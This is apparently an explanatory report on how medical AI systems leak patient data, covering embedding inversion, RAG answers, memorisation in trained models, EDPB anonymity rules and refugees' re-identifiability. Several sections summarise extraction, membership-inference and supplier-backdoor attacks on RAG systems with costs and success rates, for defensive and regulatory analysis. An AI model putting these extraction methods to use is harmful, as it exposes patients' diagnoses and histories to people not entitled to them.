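| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |

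SPARSE did better than equal noise in every category, but the attack still recovered more than a quarter of the ages, sexes and symptoms. The measure also counts only the chosen words. In one example, the researchers wanted to hide the word "coronary" in a sentence about a man with coronary disease and a previous heart attack. They counted the result as a success because the reconstruction omitted that word, although it still mentioned heart disease and a heart attack.

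Tsai and colleagues measured search quality on a medical search dataset but not on MIMIC-III. The same noise setting (*ε* = 10) reduced search quality by about 6%, compared with 14% for equal noise. A stronger setting (*ε* = 5) almost eliminated the leakage on that dataset but reduced search quality by 37%, a loss that a doctor searching for a patient's allergies could hardly accept.

Feng and colleagues use an LLM to write questions that each document could answer, then store the vectors of a varied selection of these questions instead of the documents' vectors. When a user's question resembles a stored one, the system looks up the document it belongs to. Search quality was close to that of an unprotected system. The average word overlap between the recovered text and the original document was 27%, or 34% when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. But the tests used public search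 datasets. With patient notes, a generated question such as "Which patient was beaten in detention in Libya?" would itself reveal part of the patient's history.

### When a vector is personal data

Embedding a note does not make it anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, information can relate to a person even if the link is not readily apparent and takes some processing to establish. Inversion is one way to establish that link. A hospital that embeds identifiable notes therefore has to assess the vectors separately from the text, and cannot treat them as anonymous just because humans cannot read them.

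The vectors are usually personal data for the hospital, because it still has the notes and can tell which vector belongs to which patient. They are then also personal data for a company that hosts the database on the hospital's behalf, even if the company never receives any text. An independent research institute would have to consider whether it could realistically invert the vectors and then identify someone from the result. If the embedded notes contained names, the MIMIC-III results make it hard to argue that the institute could not, at least for short passages.

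If the hospital anonymises the text before embedding it, even a perfect inversion would return only the anonymised text. An imperfect inversion might add a name, but the model would have made it up. The vectors reveal nothing about the patient that the text does not. But if the anonymisation software missed an identifier, or if a rare disease still points to one patient, the vector may contain that information too.

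A hospital that embedded its original notes and cleaned the text later would therefore need to delete the old vectors, including any in backups, and make new ones from the cleaned text.

Someone who already has a copy of a passage may not need inversion. The same encoder normally gives the same text the same vector, so they can embed their copy and look for an exact match in the store. If the store groups vectors by patient, the match would lead them to the rest of that patient's vectors. Adding even a little noise to the stored vectors would prevent an exact match, but the right vector would probably still be the closest.

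## Leaks through retrieval and generated answers

Inverting a vector takes technical skill, but someone who can query a RAG system may get the same details in a readable answer.

### From question to log

Suppose a hospital has removed the names from its notes and put them in a vector store. Each passage carries a code so that staff can search one patient's notes at a time. Before seeing the woman in the invented record, a physiotherapist opens her file and types, "What should I know before we start exercises?" Of the three passages closest to this question, one covers her forearm fracture, another her diabetes, and the third her scars and the beatings in detention. The LLM receives all three and includes everything in its answer. The physiotherapist needs to know about the fracture and the diabetes, and perhaps that touch may distress her, but not where the beatings took place.

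Information can reach the wrong person at every step.

| Step | What the system handles | Who might see too much |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's words and the patient's code | The company that runs the embedding model |
| Search | The highest-ranked passages | A user with no right to open that file |
| Prompt | The question and the full passages | The company that runs the LLM |
| Answer | A summary of the passages | The user, and anyone who reads a letter based on it |
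| Log | The question, the answer and often the passages | Technicians who cannot open the patient's chart |

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, that the right safeguard depends on where the leak starts. For example, filtering the answers does not protect passages that the LLM company has already received. Few of the reviewed papers say exactly which kind of leak they are trying to prevent. Knowing where the leak started also matters after an incident, because the hospital may have to report a data breach and will need to know who saw which data.

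An answer can also contain details that the LLM memorised in training and that are not in the stored passages. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, found that RAG chatbots revealed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many memorised contact details when they kept the conversation history as when they cleared it.

### Answers that reveal more than necessary

An LLM can reveal sensitive details about a patient even when the user does nothing wrong and the system works as designed. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *MEDPRIV-BENCH*. They took summaries of patients from published case reports and had an LLM add invented facts of four kinds: stigmatised behaviour such as drug use, mental health, social circumstances such as homelessness, and details that might identify the patient, such as a prominent job. Another LLM then wrote a question that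 a doctor or patient might ask. It was not a request for the added facts, but knowing them would help to answer it.

An answer counts as a leak if it reveals at least one added fact. In the researchers' example, a patient lives in a car and has no refrigerator for injections that must stay cold. An answer that says so is a leak, but one that only recommends storing the medicine properly is not.

Without safeguards, the models leaked something in 70% to 98% of their answers. The table shows the results of several safeguards on GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, and Med42-8B, a medical model. Another LLM graded how useful the answers were.

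| Model and safeguard | Answers with a leak | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 70.2% | 4.89 |
| GPT-5-nano, privacy instruction | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| GPT-5-nano, privacy instruction and 100-word limit | 14.8% | 4.53 |
| Med42-8B, none | 85.5% | 3.87 |
| Med42-8B, privacy instruction | 81.3% | 3.71 |
| Med42-8B, extra training on discreet answers | 50.5% | 4.25 |
| Med42-8B, random word changes | 31.3% | 3.03 |

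Telling a model to protect privacy made almost no difference with Qwen 3.6. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the share of identifying details that leaked from 36.1% to 6.2%, but the share of mental health details that leaked fell only from 88.3% to 61.1%. Extra training helped Med42-8B more, but the table's figure of 50.5% of answers containing leaks came from a favourable run. Two repeats with different random starting points left leaks in 59.9% and 62.9% of answers.

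The 100-word limit gave the best results for the effort involved, since a hospital can introduce it in an afternoon. Guan and colleagues tested it only on GPT-5-nano, which is unusually wordy. Its answers averaged 652 words in a human-reviewed sample, so a model that already writes briefly would gain less. However, the leak-detection software missed many leaks in these long answers, flagging 28% of GPT-5-nano's sampled answers while human reviewers found leaks in 41%. The true figure without the limit may therefore be higher than 54.6%, and the improvement larger. For most of the other models, the software overcounted leaks.

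The small loss of usefulness is only weak reassurance, because the grader compared each answer with a reference answer written to avoid stating the sensitive facts, so answers were not marked down for omitting them. Yet a doctor arranging refrigerated injections needs to know that the patient lives in a car. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the same fact can be appropriate to share with a treating doctor and inappropriate to share with someone else, but their test counts it as a leak either way. Their percentages measure how much sensitive detail the answers contain, and a hospital would still have to decide which staff should see it.

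### Drawing out stored passages

Some users will deliberately try to extract the stored text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, showed that they can do this just by asking questions, with the help of a standard LLM. An answer usually mixes stored details with general medical knowledge, and the method picks out the sentences that came from the store. In a test on HealthCareMagic, a public collection of online dialogues between patients and doctors, it found 93% of the answer sentences that came from the store. The researchers used only 30 questions for each collection they tested, and they counted every sentence from the store as private, whether or not it was sensitive.

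They then changed the system's instructions. In their example, these told the LLM to write "the individual" instead of "your husband", to leave out test values and to omit predictions about how long someone would live. The share of private content in the answers fell from 48.27% to 9.37%. But the researchers wrote the instructions after seeing which details had leaked, while a hospital would have to anticipate such details. Even the improved answer in their example still attributes fatigue, swelling and a narrowed heart valve to "the patient".

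More systematic attacks obtain far more. In Lyu, He and colleagues' *ALDEN* (2026), an attacker with no inside knowledge of the system sends it 250 questions, for about two cents in LLM fees. The attack obtained 574 to 636 different passages containing private information from the HealthCareMagic dialogues, depending on the LLM. At the reported speed of about 26 seconds per question, this would take less than two hours. The system had no protection of its own, but rewording the user's questions, re-ranking the passages and summarising them before the LLM saw them all left most of the leakage in place. *RAG-CT* (2026) likewise reports only marginal reductions from rephrasing and summarising in a healthcare test.

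These results come from public dialogues, and it is unclear how well they apply to hospital records. People who write to an online doctor usually describe one complaint in everyday language, whereas a hospital holds many notes about each patient, full of abbreviations and copied text. Such notes might be harder to extract cleanly, but an attacker could obtain several passages about the same patient, which would make that patient easier to identify. The LLMs may also have been trained on the public dialogues, which could make those dialogues easier to reproduce.

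A hospital also has to trust whoever supplied its LLM. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGLeak* that a supplier can alter a model so that it later leaks retrieved documents. They also found that detection filters lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

### Learning that someone is in the collection

A user may be able to find out that a clinic for torture survivors has a file on someone, even if they can't see any of the notes in it. This is called membership inference. It works because a RAG system tends to give more accurate and consistent answers about a document it holds than about one it does not. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that an attacker can measure this difference and conclude that the document is in the collection if it exceeds a set threshold.

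*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that needs only five questions, but the tests used collections of scientific and medical literature. Chen and colleagues object that earlier attacks of this kind required an exact copy of the document, which they consider unrealistic for private collections. That requirement is more realistic in healthcare, because copies of referral and discharge letters circulate among clinics, patients and relatives.

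How much the attacker learns also depends on what they already suspected. If an attack is right 70% of the time, both for a clinic's patients and for everyone else, and one resident in 1,000 is a patient, it will flag about 0.7 patients and 300 other people for every 1,000 residents. Only about one in 430 flagged people is then a patient. But if the attacker already thinks there is an even chance that a particular neighbour attends the clinic, a positive result from the same attack raises that chance to 70%.

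A refusal can also reveal who is a patient if the system replies "You do not have access to this patient" for some names and "No record found" for others. The system should give the same reply in both cases.

### Three notes about one person

The notes in a collection may each fit many people and still identify someone when a RAG system puts them together.

These example notes are invented. The diabetes clinic's note reads, "Woman in her thirties. Blood sugar still too high. Needs a Tigrinya interpreter." The physiotherapy note reads, "Old forearm fracture, now pain-free. Works nights in a bakery." The social work note reads, "Son started at the village school this autumn. Has nightmares about detention."

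Suppose the district has 50,000 adults. Of these, 40 are Tigrinya-speaking women in their thirties, 25 people work nights in a bakery and 40 have a son who has just started at that school. None of these details singles anyone out. If the three details were independent of each other, the number of people expected to match all of them by coincidence would be

40 × (25 / 50,000) × (40 / 50,000) = 0.000016.

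The details are not independent, since women in their thirties are more likely than most adults to have a child starting school. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the woman in the notes is almost certainly the only match. A hospital employee who lives in her village could recognise her from the bakery and the school, and would then learn about her diabetes, fracture and nightmares from the same answer.

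The system is designed to bring these notes together. The software uses the code on each passage to link them to one patient, and the LLM combines them into a single description. The EDPB would count the three notes as one record, so the hospital would have to assess them together.

If passages carry no code, the system may combine notes about different people. This happened in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, which used Enron emails. In one stored email, a woman introduced herself as the daughter of a former ruler of Ivory Coast, but the system's answer presented her as an employee who feared losing her job because of the crisis in that country. In a hospital or an asylum office, a mistake like this could put one person's history into another's file.

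### Checking access rights before the search

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers that tested a defence, and 108 of them reported an improvement. But only 16 considered a user who was authorised to search, such as a curious member of hospital staff, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions. Most tests also used general-knowledge questions, so the system had little sensitive information to leak.

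Controlling which passages the software can search works best. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes the usual methods, which include labelling each passage with the people who may read it, keeping a separate index for each group, and checking rights in a gateway outside the database. According to Liu and colleagues, systems that searched everything before checking the user's rights exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries in one test. In other tests, checks inside the database eliminated such leaks.

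Searching every passage and then discarding those the user may not read can also make the results worse, because forbidden passages may rank so high that the search misses permitted ones. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a separate index for each role avoids this but stores a shared passage once per role. If nurses, doctors and social workers may all read a note, the hospital has three copies of the note's vectors to protect and eventually delete.

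An LLM is a poor substitute for fixed access rules. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide which documents a person's role allowed them to see, and it was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better in the same study. But fixed rules depend on correct labels. If a clerk files a psychiatric note under general medicine, everyone with access to general medicine can retrieve it.

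For a hospital, the simplest rule may be to limit each search to the chart the user has open, as Duke's Scout does. Users could then retrieve passages only about patients whose charts they are already allowed to open, and the software could not mix in notes about anyone else. However, access rights cannot prevent an answer from disclosing too much. The physiotherapist was entitled to open the file, but the answer still included more than she needed.

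### Filters and short answers

An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters look for names, phone numbers and email addresses, so they would find nothing to remove in any of the three invented notes. Others block text copied from the stored passages.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter of the second kind on 192 Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Without it, the LLMs often copied long passages word for word. The filter removed any run of eight words that matched the source, which eliminated long copied passages. But a user who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model and 31.7% from a smaller one. In 42.5% of cases, the researchers could also tell which document an answer came from. The facts still leaked because the LLM could paraphrase them, and a paraphrase reveals a diagnosis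 just as fully as the original wording.

Filtering users' questions is another option, but filters may work less well in languages other than English. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, a filter blocked extraction attempts in English but let through 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili. A hospital or aid agency that serves refugees would need to test its filter in every language its users write in.

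The same three-question test suggests that short answers offer limited protection. Capping answers at 100 words reduces what a well-meaning user sees by accident, but a determined user can ask again. Guan and colleagues tested only single questions, so their 14.8% figure does not show how much leaks over a whole conversation. Limiting the number of questions, or triggering an alert when one user asks about many patients, would address repeated questioning more directly.

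### Adding randomness to the answer

An LLM writes by scoring every possible next token and usually choosing one of the highest. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to these scores, with more noise where the model is less certain, to stop the model from copying a patient's words.

They tested the method with 250 extraction attempts on HealthCareMagic. With one model, the number of answers that copied stored text fell from 264 to 127. The first figure exceeds the number of attempts, so it cannot be right as described, but the count roughly halved. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere reduced it to 135, so adapting the noise to the model's certainty made little difference. Both models in the study were small and several years old.

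The privacy guarantee covers only the tokens that receive extra noise, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ε they report is not a worst-case limit. At their two strictest settings, the leaks stopped entirely, but the text became unusable.

The random word changes that Guan and colleagues applied to Med42-8B work more simply. At each step, the software considers the model's *K* most likely tokens and keeps its first choice with probability

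*e*^ε / (*e*^ε + *K* − 1).

Otherwise it picks one of the others at random. At the example settings of ε = 1 and *K* = 20, the software keeps the first choice only about one time in eight, which helps explain why the answers became less useful. The ε values also add up over the answer, so 100 tokens give a total of 100, which is far too high for the guarantee to have any practical meaning. The method did reduce leaks in the test, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will do so elsewhere.

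Wang and colleagues measured how fluent the answers were but not whether their medical content was correct. In their example, the noise stops the LLM from repeating the story of a patient born with a curved spine, but the new answer gives a fracture or a tumour as the usual cause of the condition.

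## What models memorise from patient records

Deleting a note from a RAG system's store keeps it out of later answers, but a model trained on the note has no such entry to delete and may still be able to repeat parts of it.

### How training stores a record

During training, a model predicts each token of a note from the tokens before it. For a note with tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, training adjusts the weights to reduce

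loss = −Σ log *P*(*x*_t | *x*₁ … *x*_{t−1}),

which falls as the model gives the actual words a higher probability. General knowledge does most of this work. After "poorly controlled type 2", the word "diabetes" is a good guess for any patient. But no general rule predicts that the woman in the invented record broke her left forearm and not her right. The model can only get that word right reliably by storing the detail in its weights, tied to the words that come before it. This is memorisation.

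Training on a note once usually changes a model's weights very little, but the changes accumulate if the note is repeated. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that when a sequence occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once.

Medical notes contain a lot of repetition because doctors often start a new note by copying the previous one. The fracture and the beatings in Libya might then appear in the notes of every later visit, even one about the patient's blood sugar. If a passage appears in 14 notes and a developer trains a model on them three times, the model processes the passage 42 times.

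Stopping training when a model is most accurate prevents some memorisation but leaves most of it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an LLM on 10,000 inpatient records from a hospital group in Connecticut to suggest diagnoses. (Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training for a particular task.) The model was repeating noticeably more of the records by the third or fourth pass through them, but it kept getting better at diagnosing new patients until the seventh. At that point, 7.5% of its outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the training record. By the tenth pass, the share had risen to 11.6% and the diagnoses had got worse.

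### What an attacker needs to know

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a trained model reveals to people who know different things about a patient. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with nine billion weights, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 American family practices. The notes still contained names. The researchers chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, because a leak would harm these patients most.

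They then had the model write a note about a patient using details an attacker might know, and checked whether the note revealed one of these diagnoses. They excluded prompts that gave the diagnosis away. AUROC is what the New York study called AUC, here on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression | Average of all six |
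|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| The same and the name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The same, the name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, provider and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| The same appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
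| The same, the reason and the story of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Public details alone worked little better than guessing. When appointment details were added, which a relative could read on a reminder, 95.9% of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes. The outputs that copied text drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so the details of one visit also brought up text from others.

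Part of the jump may come from the form of the prompt. The appointment details were laid out like the top of a real note, so the model only had to continue it. The public details were followed by the words "patient note:", a format much less like the training text. An attacker who knew the practice's template and guessed the missing entries might do better than the results in the upper rows of the table.

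### Telling memory from a good guess

A model might also guess a diagnosis correctly without having seen the patient's notes, since age and sex make some diagnoses more likely. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore compared four groups of 100 patients for each diagnosis, divided by whether the patients had the diagnosis and whether their notes were in the training data. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

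With public details, the average AUROC was the same for patients inside and outside the training data. With the appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for patients inside the training data. The difference was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The model could do no better than guess the HIV status of patients it had not been trained on. The two sets of patients compared for HIV had different proportions of men and women, but within each set the patients with and without HIV were well matched on sex, so this probably explains little of the difference.

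The AUROC figures cover only outputs that mention the diagnosis at all. Averaged over the six kinds of prompt, about a third of the outputs for abortion and for HIV did, so an attacker would often learn nothing.

Whenever the model attributed HIV to a patient based on appointment details, it was right. But nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of everyone in the training data. The model made no false attributions among about 110 patients without HIV, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3% for such patients. If that rate were 1%, a search through 10,000 patients from the training data would produce 99 false disclosures and at most 90 true ones. The result is therefore more worrying for a patient whose partner already suspects HIV than for a patient picked at random.

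Much of the copied text also reveals nothing personal. When the prompt contained appointment details, 36% of the tokens that overlapped with the patient's notes were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% in those of more than 8,000 patients. The 95.9% figure therefore overstates how often the model revealed something personal.

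Of the passages the model copied that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that copying text forward from one note to another increases memorisation. This is plausible, but proving it would also require knowing how often the passages the model did not memorise were repeated.

### Training on de-identified notes

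The strongest prompts in this test consisted almost entirely of identifiers. If a hospital had removed names, birth dates, visit dates and practices before training, the same prompts would have had little to match. The results are best treated as a rough upper limit on the risk from de-identified notes used to train the same model in the same way, but they do not show how much lower the actual risk is.

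The risk after identifiers are removed is unlikely to be zero. Removal tools miss some identifiers, and a tool that misses an unusual name once may miss it in every copied-forward version of the record. That repetition makes memorisation more likely. The remaining text can also act as a prompt. Someone who knows about the invented patient's Tigrinya interpreter, diabetes and broken forearm could type in those details and let the model continue the text.

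Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model, trained on identifiable records, reproduced 3,192 identifiers in 10,000 outputs (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations). The researchers then read 200 outputs that closely resembled the original records and found 98 sensitive details, including addictions, family circumstances and unusual treatments. These would survive the removal of identifiers because a standard removal tool would not search for them.

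They also tested Me-LLaMA-13B, which other developers had trained partly on MIMIC-III, a set of American intensive-care records published without names. Given 50 tokens of a note, the model repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of what followed in 15.3% of cases. Llama 2, a related model without the medical training, did so in 0.1%. The Llama 2 version tested was about half the size, but size can hardly explain a 150-fold difference, since another medical model's rate only doubled when its size grew tenfold. So models do memorise de-identified notes, but an attacker would still need the first lines of a note to extract the rest, and some of the repeated text may be template text.

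### Models trained on codes

Some medical models are trained on time-ordered codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results instead of prose. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined one trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer set of de-identified hospital records. The model never confidently predicted a sensitive diagnosis from demographic details alone. When it was given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, its AUROC for mental health diagnoses rose from 0.60 to 0.72.

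The researchers point out that this need not be memorisation. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It was harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old when the prompt included little more than a history of falls. To distinguish memorisation from general patterns, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably linked it to one person. In the two examples they show, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

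It was also difficult to tell whether a patient was in the training data, because the model's scores for patients inside and outside it did not differ significantly. Tonekaboni and colleagues are more concerned about patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis that occurs only once, because they are easier to identify if anything does leak. Two of the rare codes they tested raised concern, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. Both codes practically state the sensitive diagnosis, so the model may have inferred it from the code rather than memorised it.

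A cleaner test of memorisation uses information that medical knowledge can't predict. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records before training a small model on them. The model could only recover the labels better than chance by memorising them. Its AUROC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, which is chance, for others, so it had memorised something, but very little. A separate version of the model, trained without the labels, generated a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in its training data who had that diagnosis, and in 16.8% for similar patients who were not in the data.

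Stibbe and colleagues then trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted, meaning that it fitted those patients' records closely but performed worse on new ones. The model recovered the label for practically every one of the 1,000 patients. The researchers overfitted it deliberately to check that their test could detect strong memorisation, but a clinic that trains repeatedly on a few hundred patients could produce a similarly overfitted model by accident.

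### Synthetic notes

A hospital can also train on synthetic notes, which a model writes about invented patients. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. Synthetic notes may not protect patients if the model that writes them learned from real notes, because it can memorise the real notes and reproduce details from them.

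Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues used membership inference in *De-identification Is Not Enough* (2024) and found that when synthetic notes were about as useful as real ones for training a model on a clinical task, they also carried similar privacy risks. Xin and colleagues' synthetic patient descriptions revealed little but did not help in answering exam questions. A developer can avoid the risk by using a generator that has never processed the hospital's records, but its notes will not reflect what is particular about that hospital's patients.

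### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the GDPR's definition of anonymous data to AI models. The Board considers that information from training records can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and data protection authorities must examine each case. A model designed to answer questions about particular people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

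For any other model, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the weights must be insignificant. The likelihood that questions to the model would produce such data, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person concerned, given the means reasonably likely to be used. The model in Ronaghi and colleagues' study would almost certainly fail, because an appointment reminder was enough to make it output patients' diagnoses.

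The developer has to supply the evidence. Authorities should look at how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation. They should also check how the model was tested against known attacks, including membership inference and the repetition of training text. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence that the model resists only the attacks the test covers. A model that anyone can download needs stricter testing than one that only hospital staff can use. Filtering a model's answers may make it less likely to reveal training data when questioned, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data.

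The EDPB's list includes the ratio of training data to weights. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had nine weights for every token of patient notes, while Stibbe and colleagues' had about one weight for every six tokens. This difference may help explain why Ronaghi and colleagues' model memorised so much more, although it was also trained on prose with names in it, and its weights already held what it had learned from other text.

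If the documentation does not convince the authority that the model is anonymous, the developer may have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record. The EDPB based this opinion partly on its predecessor's 2014 guidance on anonymisation. The 2026 draft guidelines will replace that guidance once final, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

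### Matched patients and the regulators' test

Researchers can approximate the EDPB's test with and without a person's record by comparing patients in the training data with a matched group of patients who were never in it. This takes less computation than removing one patient's record and training a large model again. If the model reveals more about the patients in its training data, general medical knowledge cannot explain the difference.

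The comparison estimates roughly how much, on average, a patient's record affects what the model reveals about that patient. A clear gap, such as the one for HIV, is strong evidence that the model reveals information from particular records. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence of anonymity, because the model could still repeat word for word the record of one patient with an unusual history, whom the legal standard also protects.

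Random labels come closer to the ideal because chance decides who gets which label, so the groups cannot differ in ways the researchers failed to match. But a model that has not memorised a meaningless letter might still have memorised a striking story from a patient's record. A hospital would do well to run both tests and then look separately at the patients for whom the model scored highest.

### If the training was unlawful

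If a company trains a model on hospital notes without a valid legal basis, a data protection authority can fine it, order it to delete some or all of the training data, or, if proportionate, order it to delete the model. The effect on later uses depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

If a model contains personal data that a company processed unlawfully to train it, and the company goes on using the model, the data protection authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If a hospital obtains the model from the company, the hospital is responsible for its own use. The EDPB expects the hospital to have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. These checks should be more thorough when the risks to the people in the data are greater, as they usually would be for medical records.

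If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and a breach during training does not make later use unlawful, though the authority can still penalise the company for that breach. Developers therefore have a strong reason to call their models anonymous, but the EDPB stresses that the claim alone is not enough.

The opinion does not cover the rules on special category data, although the Board notes that using such data is prohibited unless an exemption applies. If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, and a doctor's notes nearly always contain at least one.

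### Reducing what the model retains

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It suits medical notes well, but software that deletes only exact copies will miss many repeated passages, because doctors who copy a note forward often change a date or a dose. Ronaghi and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise near-duplicates more readily too, so the software needs to look for similar passages. Even then, one copy of each passage remains, and training repeats it if it makes several passes over the data.

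Differentially private training limits the influence of each example. At each step, the software works out the change *g*_i that example *i* would make to the weights, shrinks it if it exceeds a limit *C*, and adds random noise to the total for a batch of *B* examples:

change = (1/*B*) × (Σ *g*_i × min(1, *C*/|*g*_i|) + noise).

Differentially private training limits how far any single example can move the weights, and adds noise that hides most of the example's remaining influence. Google used this method for the entire training of VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025, with an ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but estimated that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

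VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. The average patient in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 37,110 tokens of notes, or about 36 sequences. Adding up the ε values for those sequences gives a limit of around 72 for all of one patient's notes, which is no meaningful guarantee. To protect the whole patient, a hospital would have to treat all of their notes as one example, which requires either more noise for the same ε or many more patients.

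Unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence after training. Ordinary further training does not do this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions and found that, of the clinical-guideline passages memorised by either the original or the fine-tuned version, 62% to 87% were memorised by both, depending on the length of the prompt. Methods designed for unlearning do better, but they may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models still retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a routine way to make a model smaller.

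The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to train again without it. This may take less computing than it sounds, because a hospital can start from the same openly available model and repeat only its own training. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, three passes over a billion tokens with a nine-billion-weight model take about 1.6 × 10^20 operations. One data-centre GPU that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need just under five days. The hospital must keep the original model and a list of the records used in each version, and withdraw every copy of the old weights.

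## Why refugees are easier to identify and harder to protect

The leaks described so far could affect any patient. If the patient is a refugee, fewer other people fit the same description, and the person trying to find them may be beyond the reach of European law.

### One match or 216

Suppose the woman in the invented record lives in a district with 400 Eritreans and 180,000 native-born residents, and 2% of each group have diabetes. Women make up 40% of the Eritreans, and 30% of those women are in their thirties. For the native-born residents, the corresponding figures are 50% and 12%. All of these figures are assumed.

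| | Eritreans | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 400 | 180,000 |
| Women | 160 | 90,000 |
| Women in their thirties | 48 | 10,800 |
| Women in their thirties with diabetes | about 1 | 216 |

An expected number of one does not make her the only match. The chance that none of the other 47 Eritrean women in their thirties has diabetes is 0.98^47, or about 39%. Someone who could list everyone who fits the description, and picked one of them at random, would choose the right woman with probability

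(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*),

where *n* is the number of women of her origin and age, including her, and *p* is the share with the illness. This gives about 65% for the Eritrean woman and 0.5% for a native-born woman of the same age with diabetes. To hide the Eritrean woman in a group of 216, the hospital would have to replace her district with an area the size of 225 such districts. Germany has about 400.

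Both groups probably contain fewer matches than the table shows. The calculation assumes that sex, age and illness are independent within each group, but type 2 diabetes is less common at 35 than at 65.

Her injuries narrow the search further. If one in ten of the women had a healed forearm fracture, whether or not they had diabetes, the chance that the Eritrean woman is the only match would rise from 39% to 91%. About 22 native-born women would still match with the same fracture. Her scars may add little, because the same beatings could have caused them and the fracture. Her route through Libya may also add little, because many Eritreans came to Europe that way. The mention of a Tigrinya interpreter matters mainly if the hospital deletes the word "Eritrea", since most Tigrinya speakers come from Eritrea or northern Ethiopia.

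The data must be anonymous for everyone in it, so this one woman could make the whole dataset personal data. A hospital that considered only its typical patient, who is in a group of 216, might overlook her and call its records anonymous. The hospital could leave refugees out of the dataset, but research on the remaining records would not cover refugees' health.

### Asylum rulings on the web

These details are useful only to someone who can find out whom they describe, and published court rulings can help with that. A judge deciding an asylum case has to explain whether the applicant's story is credible and what would happen to them if they returned. The ruling may therefore describe their home region, journey, family and injuries, even if the court removes their name.

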